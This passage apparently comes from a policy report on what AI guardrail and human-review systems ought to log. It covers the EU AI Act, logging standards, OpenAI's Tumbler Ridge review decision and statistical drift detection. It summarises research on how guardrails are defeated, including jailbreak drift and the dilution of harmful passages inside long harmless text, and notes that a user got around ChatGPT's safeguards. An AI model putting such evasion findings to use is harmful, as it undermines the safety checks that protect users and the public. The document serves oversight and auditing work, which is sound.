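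The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Those logs must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list covers only the faces that matched, a gap also found in guardrail logs. An investigator can study false matches but may have no images for studying missed matches.

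The Act's high-risk category covers certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it has many users. If a bank used a chatbot's underlying model to score loan applicants, the scoring system would need logs under Article 12, but the chatbot would not. The pharmacist's assistant, if sold in Europe, would be harder to classify because it might count as a medical device, depending on what its maker intended it for.

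The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Article 12 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. For Annex I products, the European Commission can limit requirements such as Article 12 where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

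Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies will probably disagree with regulators about whether a new guardrail classifier is a significant change. If it does not count as one, a company could replace the component that decides what to block and still have no duty under Article 12 to log its decisions.

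Another part of the amended Act gives providers of some general chatbots a reason to keep guardrail records now. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards can include prompt guardrails and content filters, and are adequate if they reflect the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The preamble doesn't prescribe any log fields, but a provider would struggle to demonstrate that its guardrail worked in live use without records of what the guardrail did.

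### The standards field by field

The table covers OWASP's cheat sheet, the OCSF and OpenTelemetry formats as they stood in 2025, and the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The European draft shares the last column because it relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for technical content. SP 800-92 and Article 12 have no column because neither specifies the fields of a chatbot's log entry.

"Optional" includes fields a developer could reasonably adapt, such as OCSF's confidence score. "Absent" means a developer would have to use free text or a custom field. "Expected" marks items on VDE's list, which doesn't separate the draft's requirements from its recommendations.

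| Field | OWASP | OCSF | OpenTelemetry | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | Required | Required | Expected |
| User or account | Required if known | Optional | Optional | Expected where privacy permits |
| Link to related events | Optional | Optional | Required | Required if needed to manage risk |
| Harm category | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Policy version | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent |
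| Classifier version | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Score | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Action taken | Optional | Optional | Optional, for blocked answers | Optional |
| What the user saw | Optional | Absent | Optional | Expected for errors |
| Failed check | Required as an error | Optional | Required as an error | Expected |
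| User's text | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

A company could meet every requirement in any one of these columns and still not be able to show why the guardrail blocked the pharmacist. OCSF comes closest if the company fills in the optional fields, because an investigator could use the policy version to look up the threshold.

### Should companies choose what to log?

One argument for letting a risk assessment determine what to log is that AI systems vary widely. A single list that covered a chatbot, a factory sensor and a program that grades exams would be either very short or full of irrelevant fields. Logging needs also change after release. The ISO/IEC draft states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". A list written in 2023 might well have left out the sub-agents that now make some tool calls hard to trace. Logging also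 costs money, can slow a system down, and creates a store of personal information that someone could steal. A company that has to justify logging each event may collect less of that information.

However, the company that chooses which events to log is also the one whose mistakes the logs might expose. Even a company acting in good faith may choose badly. Engineers tend to think of a guardrail as protection against risk, so their assessment may lead them to log attacks carefully and give little thought to harmless requests that the guardrail blocked. By the time complaints show that the assessment was wrong, the details that weren't logged are gone. The CEN draft requires companies to keep reassessing which events to log, but that helps only with later cases.

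Free choice also makes companies hard to compare. BSI's proposal reported that AI auditors had trouble with how companies defined their metrics and passed on technical information. It recommended a common machine-readable format that companies could extend to suit their own systems. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 is looser, with only an optional example data structure in an annex. It also allows companies to log more often during a cyberattack. That is sensible for the security team, but an auditor who sees more entries needs to know whether attacks increased or the company recorded more of them.

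The variety of AI systems is a much stronger reason to leave open which events are logged than which fields each record contains. A recipe chatbot and a drug-information assistant may have good reasons to log different shares of their allowed traffic, or to keep different amounts of text. But when either logs a block based on a score, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the version of the rules. These take a few dozen bytes and reveal far less about the user than the question does, so storage and privacy are weak reasons for leaving them out.

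## What should be recorded when a person reviews a flag?

When a guardrail passes a flag to a member of staff, the reviewer reads some conversations, compares them with a written test, and decides whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or call the police. An investigator could explain the pharmacist's block from the score and the threshold, but a reviewer's decision leaves no comparable record unless the reviewer writes one. A school shooting in Canada shows how much can later depend on that record.

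### The decision in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The most direct description of the decision comes from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, who wrote to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. O'Leary said that an automated system had detected the account, which then went to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, but no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that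 the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. The newspaper also found that some safety staff wanted the police alerted, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

O'Leary also disclosed a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones, who read large parts of both chat histories, reported that the user got around the chatbot's safeguards on the second account and, on the day of the attack, was still asking it about shootings.

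A good review record would show much of what the public still doesn't know, including how many of the staff wanted to call the police, what they had read, and who decided against it. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and Vennavally-Rao reports that the company declined to answer any of his questions.

Even the wording of the test is uncertain. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, which journalists were quoting by late August 2025, allowed a referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter refers to "planning", and OpenAI's policy of April 2026 to "imminent and credible risk". A reviewer could reach different answers under these wordings, since someone can be a threat without having planned anything. All three texts date from after June 2025, and an outsider can't tell which wording the reviewers were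 using when they made the decision.

### Who wants the records now

Victims and their families have filed dozens of lawsuits in federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the account. The government of British Columbia sued in October. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, partly because the witnesses and records are there. The police, school and medical records probably are, but the records of the June 2025 review are presumably OpenAI's own.

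OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it told the court that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

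British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on whether the public could see the shooter's conversations. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the court to keep them sealed and gave three reasons, none of which persuaded her:

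- **The police investigation.** Neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor any provincial body had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it.
- **The Stored Communications Act,** a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company could not itself consent to disclosure.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** Corley called the reference to it "vague". The sealing motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest.

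The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge also called a blanket request especially inappropriate when the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions of operational guidance on weapons and references to third parties.

According to Bot Mutiny's account of the order, the documents due on 8 December were the plaintiffs' amended complaints and briefs, which quote the conversations. The complete logs are an exhibit to one complaint, and the two sides had 14 days to file their arguments about sealing them. News reports described the ruling less precisely, as a release of the chat logs on 8 December.

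The ruling did not concern reviewers' notes or decide whether OpenAI is liable. But the plaintiffs' case depends on what the company knew in June 2025, so they have good reason to ask for the notes next. Anyone designing a review form should assume that a judge may eventually read the completed forms.

### The fields of a review record

A hypothetical case, less serious than the real one, shows what the form should record. A classifier flags three messages, across two conversations, in which a user describes an attack on a former employer's office. The user says it is for a screenplay. A reviewer bans the account and does not call the police.

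```
review_id            rv-2207
flags                gr-81c0, gr-81d4, gr-8203
reviewer             staff-19
time_utc             2026-09-14T09:10Z to 09:52Z
material_seen        2 conversations, 31 turns, copies at
                     restricted-store/r-2207
material_not_seen    12 older conversations, 4 images
test_applied         police-referral-v7
findings             target: former employer, named
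                     means: none mentioned
                     timing: none mentioned
options_considered   dismiss, ban, expert advice, police
decision             ban, no referral
reason               names real staff, so not only fiction;
                     no sign of preparation
disagreement         staff-22 favoured referral
approved_by          lead-04
linked_accounts      none found, search run 2026-09-14
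user_notice          message-11-v3
appeal               none
reopened             2026-11-02 under v8, see rv-3120
```

O'Leary defends the June decision as based on "what we could see at that time". Nobody outside the company can assess that defence without a record of what the reviewers opened, such as a `material_seen` field. If they opened only the flagged messages, OpenAI should show reviewers more, but if they read the whole history, the problem lies in the test or in their judgement. The record should also show whether the reviewers saw what users said about themselves. Corley wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, and a court may well ask whether the reviewers had seen that. The record should point to saved copies of the material, because the user can delete or continue a conversation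 after the review.

The `test_applied` field serves the same purpose as the policy version in an automated decision. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its newer criteria. The conversations have not changed, so the different answer comes from the new test, just as the pharmacist's question passed once the company had raised the threshold. The different answer doesn't show whether the reviewers applied the old test correctly, which can be checked only with the old wording and their findings.

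Old cases are much easier to search if reviewers record a finding for each element of the test. OpenAI loosened its criteria because users might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. A company that had recorded those three findings separately could list every case that failed only because the timing was missing. If it had recorded only "threshold not met", its staff would have to reread everything.

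A ban and a police referral are separate decisions with separate tests, so a record that contains only "banned" doesn't show whether anyone considered a referral. OpenAI's reviewers can also escalate a case for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent about signs of acute distress. A reviewer who rejects one of these options should record that decision and the reason for it, even if the explanation is only a few words long.

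The record should have a separate field for disagreement among staff. Suppose staff-22 wanted to call the police. If lead-04 read the argument and rejected it, a court can examine that judgement. If lead-04 never heard about the disagreement, the escalation process failed, and retraining the reviewers would not fix it. The press reports about Tumbler Ridge are consistent with either case. The record can identify staff by number instead of name, because people who make such decisions may face threats when the records become public, as long as the company keeps a protected list of whose number is whose.

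The `linked_accounts` field has to distinguish "none found" from "not searched", just as a guardrail record needs a check status. It should also include the date of the search, because a banned user may open a new account the following week. If staff later find a second account, they should add the link to the old review, so that whoever handles the next flag sees that the company has already banned this person for violence.

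The last field would have been the most useful in Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts several months before her letter, but she doesn't mention the company applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. If the new criteria were in force before February, rechecking those accounts might have brought the June account back to a reviewer in time. That is hindsight, and rereading old cases takes staff away from new flags, but a change in the criteria is an obvious time to reopen cases that narrowly failed the old ones. The new review should get its own entry, because overwriting the old one would erase the evidence of the company's first judgment.

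### What a count of police referrals leaves out

Under OpenAI's April 2026 policy, staff use structured criteria to investigate the most serious cases in depth, and can refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or timing. On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. The company now seems to contact the police at least as often as governments ask it for the text of conversations, though the two counts cover different periods.

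It is hard to learn much else from the figure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no number for any earlier quarter. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also notes the missing baseline. An increase could come from more dangerous users, a looser test, better detection or more people using ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

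Review records could make that report far more informative, most usefully by adding the number of cases that reached the in-depth stage but did not lead to a referral, broken down by version of the test. Two hundred referrals out of 250 in-depth cases would suggest that reviewers call the police about most cases that reach them. Two hundred out of 20,000 would suggest that the test is demanding, and that the company had worried about many people and done nothing further.

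The record of each referral should also include which police force received it, when, exactly what the company sent, and what the police found. The findings will often be missing, because police forces have no general duty to report back to a chatbot company. They are still worth following up on, because without them OpenAI has little way of learning whether the people it refers to the police are dangerous or, for example, writing fiction.

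### When the reviewer gets it wrong

Suppose the user in the invented case really is a screenwriter. The writer can't answer a notice that the account "violated our policies", but could respond with the script if the notice named the violence policy and the dates of the conversations. The company may reasonably omit some details, since an exact explanation would also help a dangerous user avoid the next flag. It should therefore store its full reason separately from the message it sent, so that an appeal reviewer can see what the user had a chance to rebut.

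OpenAI's policy covers appeals in one sentence, under which people can appeal and the company reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". That may just be loose wording, but a reviewer who looks for confirmation of the first decision will probably find it. The record should show whether a different person handled the appeal, what new material the user supplied, and what was wrong with the original decision, such as incorrect facts, a misread rule, or a mistaken link to someone else's account. OpenAI's bans can extend to a person's other accounts, so a mistaken link can shut out a relative who shares the same computer.

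Recording the cause of each error also helps identify patterns across cases. If the records behind Anthropic's 42,000 successful appeals contain only "overturned", nobody can tell whether thousands of those errors came from one faulty classifier or from unrelated misjudgements.

A mistaken police referral is worse than a mistaken account suspension, because the person may never learn why officers visited, and restoring the account doesn't undo the visit. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, Al-Sibai described users as "incensed" that the company was scanning their chats. A company that later clears someone can at least send the police a correction if it recorded what it told them and whom it told.

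### What Europe's database shows about reason fields

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons for their moderation decisions on a very large scale. A service that removes a post or suspends an account over what the user posted must generally tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or contract term the user broke, and how to contest the decision. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automation alone. The Act was written with posts and listings in mind, and how it applies to private chatbot conversations is less settled, although OpenAI publishes transparency reports under it.

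Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send these statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers have studied what the companies enter there.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms' stated grounds, restrictions, speed and use of automation, and checked the entries against the companies' own transparency reports. The platforms followed the database's structure only partly, and some of it did not suit what they needed to report. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's data was the worst.

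*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automated methods. One of the main reasons platforms gave was that the content fell outside the "scope" of their service, which gives a reader almost no information about what was wrong with it.

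In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues combined a legal analysis of the Act with a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency, but concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms so much discretion that compliance remains a problem.

In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) studied 1.58 billion decisions by eight platforms over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no significant change in enforcement around the vote, but could not tell whether the platforms had carried on as before or the database was too coarse to show a change. The problems that researchers had noted in the database's first months persisted.

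A mandatory field ensures an entry, but the entry may be worthless. A reviewer in a hurry will tend to choose "other policy violation" if the form offers it. Companies can reduce this by tracking how often each reviewer picks the vaguest category and by requiring reviewers to identify the passage that supports their reason. If they have kept the text, they can also have a second person read a sample of cases and judge whether the recorded reason fits. Outside researchers can't do this with the European database, because its entries leave out the moderated posts.

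The comparison is limited because most entries in the European database describe automated decisions, and nobody could write an individual explanation for 3.5 million of them a day. But decisions about whether to call the police are rare enough for someone to write two honest sentences about each.

### Would honest notes be too dangerous to write?

A company's lawyers may well dislike the `disagreement` field. In a negligence case, an entry showing that a colleague favoured calling the police could be the plaintiffs' strongest evidence. It would also undermine a defence like the one in the Florida case, that the company could not have known. Review creates legal risk even when nobody gets hurt. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by users who allege that outside contractors read their conversations without consent. A detailed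 log of who opened each conversation would help to prove such a claim. Reviewers who expect lawyers to read their notes may write less or settle hard cases by phone, leaving the company with completed forms that don't record its actual reasoning.

This is a serious objection, but leaving out the notes offers less protection than it seems to. The disagreement at OpenAI reached The Wall Street Journal anyway, and the company now has to answer a press account of it. Missing records also create legal risk. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have asked a judge to sanction the company, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

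Records can also help a company defend itself. OpenAI accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and its reply relies on counts from the conversations. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But the plaintiffs could describe those refusals as warnings to the company. A note from June 2025 would be much better evidence of reasonable care than a letter written after eight people had died, if the note showed that reviewers had read the relevant conversations, applied the test then in force and explained why the case fell short.

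The risk to candour is a good reason to keep the form narrow. Reviewers should record what they saw, what they found under each element of the test, and who disagreed and why. They don't need to speculate about the user's character or the company's liability, and questions for lawyers can go through a separate channel, where legal privilege may protect them. Some notes will still hurt the company, and the most damaging ones, which show that staff recognised a danger and did nothing, are also the ones a court most needs to see.

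## How can records show that a guardrail is getting worse?

Detecting drift requires comparing thousands of decisions over months, whereas an investigator can settle the pharmacist's complaint from a handful of records about one evening. Most services already count their blocks, so people usually check that number first. But the block count can stay the same while the guardrail misses four times as many harmful requests.

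### Why a steady block count proves little

The share of requests that a guardrail blocks depends on three other rates:

```
block rate = prevalence × detection rate
             + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate
```

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guardrail gets worse between March and September:

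| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.53% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 5,295 |
| Total blocks | 5,895 | 5,895 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 400 |

The two changes would cancel out exactly only by coincidence, but the number of blocks is a weak signal of declining detection even when they don't. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so about 85% of the March blocks are false positives. If the false positive rate had stayed at 0.5%, the same loss of detection would have reduced total blocks by only 5%, which a team could easily attribute to a quiet month.

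*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), a study of how to monitor safety classifiers, points out that harm a classifier misses counts as passed traffic and leaves the block count unchanged. Using the block rate to estimate how much traffic is harmful has a related flaw, because it treats everything above the threshold as certainly harmful and everything below it as certainly harmless (*Calibrate-Extrapolate*, 2024).

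If the company reviewed a random sample of 1,000 blocks from each month, it would find about 153 harmful requests in March and 102 in September, a difference too large to be likely by chance. But the number could also fall because users sent fewer harmful requests. If they had sent only 667 in September and the guardrail had still caught 90%, it would also have blocked 600 and missed only 67. To tell whether the guardrail got worse or users sent fewer harmful requests, the company has to look at the requests the guardrail let through.

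That takes four kinds of record:

- **Totals of all requests**, broken down by guardrail version, with failed checks counted separately.
- **The score of every request**, allowed or blocked, with the threshold and the length of the text. For a million requests, this comes to tens of megabytes.
- **Reviewed samples of both blocked and allowed requests**, including the chance each request had of entering the sample.
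- **The date of every change** to the policy, the classifier, the model, the system prompt and the reviewers' instructions.

### Sampling the requests that got through

The simplest method is to review a random sample of allowed requests. A sample of 10,000 from the 994,105 allowed in September would contain about four missed harmful requests, compared with about one in a sample of the same size from March. Those numbers are too small to show reliably that the guardrail is getting worse. If the company raised an alarm whenever reviewers found three or more missed requests, it would raise a false alarm in about 8% of months like March and fail to raise one in about 24% of months like September.

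A better method is to divide the allowed requests into bands by score and review a larger share of those near the threshold, where misses are usually more common. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The company then scales the result for each band back up to the band's full size:

```
estimated misses = sum over all bands of
    requests in band × harmful requests found ÷ requests reviewed
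```

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and 20,000 of the allowed September requests score between 0.40 and 0.80. These include 360 of the 400 misses, and the other 974,105 allowed requests include 40. Reviewers read 5,000 requests from each band. They should find about 90 harmful requests in the upper band and most likely none in the lower. The estimated total is then 20,000 × 90 ÷ 5,000, or 360, plus zero for the lower band. If 80 of the 100 misses in March were in the upper band, reviewers would have found about 20 there, so the change to 90 would be hard to overlook. The typical error in the estimated total for September also falls by about half, from around 200 to around 95, for the same amount of reading.

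This method works even when the scores are poor. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends it for measuring how much harmful content platforms miss, and notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because a person makes the final judgement on each sampled item.

Pinterest has used a similar design every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking classifier scores into account raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. In a simulation where the scores were much worse at separating violations from other content, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of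 the truth on average, but their margin of error grew by 63%.

Some of the reviewing time should go to requests that score far below the threshold. If a new kind of harmful request scores 0.02, reviewers who read only requests near the threshold will never see it. Pinterest's formula adds a small constant to every item's score, so even the lowest-scoring items have some chance of selection.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most in the lower band. Dobi and colleagues show that the block-rate formula applies to reviewers as well as guardrails. When only 0.1% of items are violations, a reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations will produce about as many false detections as true ones. In the September sample, the same error rate would add about five false hits to each band. This would change the upper band's count only slightly, from 90 to 95. But each hit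 in the lower band stands for 195 requests, so five false hits would add almost 1,000 false misses to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss in the lower band. Pinterest does something similar when an alert fires, sending the items that most influence the estimate to policy experts.

Pinterest now has a language model label the samples, and people check a random subset. This cuts the cost by more than 90%. Pinterest uses the model's labels only for statistics, never to take action against a user. An AI service that samples private conversations would have good reason to do the same.

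### Comparing scores over time

Reviewing samples takes time, but software can compare scores every hour without human review. One method is the population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit scores. An analyst divides the scores into bands and records each band's share of requests in a reference month and in the current month. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results for all the bands.

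Suppose the drug-information assistant signs up several poison centres, whose staff ask about overdoses all day:

| Score | Share before | Share after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 0.0118 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.0416 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.0166 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0069 |
| 0.80 and above | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0042 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0811 |

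By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a major shift. Here the index is 0.08 even though the guardrail is blocking twice as large a share of requests, so a team that relied on the rule would do nothing. The top band is too small to affect the index much, so the team should track it separately.

The index would be even less useful for detecting the decline between March and September. The share of requests above the threshold doesn't change, and the other bands may change by only a few hundred requests in a million. Comparing scores can reveal a large change in the mix of traffic, but not a few hundred extra misses.

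Published tests of such monitors mostly involve large changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the table above, that gap is ten percentage points, at a score of 0.20. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference set. Across 800 simulated runs, it detected 86.8% of shifts without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 requests on average.

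That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference set of harmless ones. Leong acknowledges that the test measures whether a monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated.

Sandoval and Topcu more directly trained small programs to read a classifier's internal state and estimate the chance that its decision was wrong, one for passed items and one for blocked items. When they mixed ten unfamiliar categories of harm into the traffic of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open screening model, their monitor detected all ten. But by the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic, over a hundred times the share of harmful requests in the March and September example. The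 method also requires access to the classifier's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't normally have.

Some changes do not show up in the inputs. If a harmless phrase becomes slang for a drug, messages containing it look the same as before, but the right decision about them is different. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of how classifiers perform under such changes, reports that when the inputs stayed the same and the correct outcomes shifted by 2.5%, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

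### Replaying a test set and running two guardrails at once

If a team sends the same stored texts through the guardrail every week, a change in the results can't come from a change in what users send. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used this approach from outside the companies in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, and every two weeks they submitted it to OpenAI's moderation service and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat it. They confirmed the announced change that GPT-5 refuses less often than GPT-4.1. They also found unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. As outsiders, they could date these changes but not explain them. A company that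 keeps dated records of its own updates could also explain them.

A fixed test set becomes outdated because it covers only the kinds of harm its writers knew about. A public test set can also overstate how well a guardrail works if the guardrail was trained on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guardrails scored between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones. A company should keep its test set private and add recent misses to it, but report results for the original cases separately so that they stay comparable over time.

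Before replacing a guardrail, a company can run the old and new versions on the same live requests while letting only the old one block them. Suppose the September rates belong to a new classifier under trial. If the two versions otherwise agree, the old one alone would block 300 harmful requests, and the new one alone would block 300 harmless ones. Staff could read all 600 disagreements in a few days and find every harmful request that only the new version would miss. By comparison, a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about three of them.

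The comparison can't reveal the 100 harmful requests that both versions miss. It is also harder to interpret after a block, because a user who rewords a request is responding to the version that blocked it. To allow the comparison later, the company has to store both versions' scores and decisions under one request ID and record which version's decision was applied.

### Working out what changed

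A change in the numbers may be due to the users, the model, the guardrail or the people who review its decisions. Stored cases help to tell these causes apart. The table shows what to expect if only one of the four has changed.

| What changed | Guardrail's decisions on stored texts | Model's answers to stored prompts | Reviewers' labels for stored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Same | Same | Same |
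| Model | Same | Different | Same |
| Guardrail | Different | Same | Same |
| Reviewers | Same | Same | Different |

A guardrail can get worse as users bring new topics and wording, and as some deliberately try to get round it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, although nobody had altered it. Retraining it every week on its own labels largely solved the problem for jailbreaks that evolved gradually, but the paper warns that this fails for completely new kinds of attack.

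Users can also defeat a guardrail unintentionally by pasting in longer documents. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on harmful passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful texts the guardrails detected fell by 50 percentage points on average. Detection fell much less when the added text was copies of the harmful passage, so the main problem was dilution by harmless text.

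Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66% to 14.5%, while its false positive rate fell from about 8% to 2%. A team that watched only blocks and complaints would conclude that the guardrail was improving. If the records include the length of each text, the team can calculate detection rates for short and long texts separately.

**Model.** A new model may write longer answers, or refuse more requests itself and leave the output guardrail less to block. A change in the model is easier to mistake for a change in the guardrail when the guardrail is a classifier that reads the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text. Replacing the model then changes the classifier's input, so its decisions on stored texts will change too, and only the dates of the updates can show which component was responsible.

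*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) imitated such an update by adding small random changes to the embeddings. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. Such errors would not gather near the threshold, which is another reason to keep sampling the lowest scores. The experiment shows how such a classifier could fail but not how often one does, since the paper cautions that real updates may change embeddings differently.

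Sometimes a company changes its own guardrail, as when the drug-information assistant's threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and the date of the change is enough to explain a sudden fall in blocks. A fall is harder to explain when a supplier made the change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used screening service, varied enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models being compared. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which commercial AI services changed without notice, and warns that the system a company describes in its compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers use. A company that rents its guardrail can't log changes it doesn't know about, so it needs the weekly replay to detect them.

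**Reviewers.** If reviewers become stricter about what counts as harmful, the guardrail's measured false positive rate falls even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Tired or hurried reviewers can also hide a real problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from model training in which automated monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. The flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

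A company can check whether its reviewers' labelling has changed by adding old cases that have agreed answers to their queue without marking them. It should do the same when a language model does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues found that individual models differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so replacing the labelling model could look like a change in the guardrail.

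### Anthropic's search of its stored test runs

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to measure. In July 2026, Anthropic needed to answer a question it had not planned for, and could answer it only because it had kept complete records of runs nobody had flagged.

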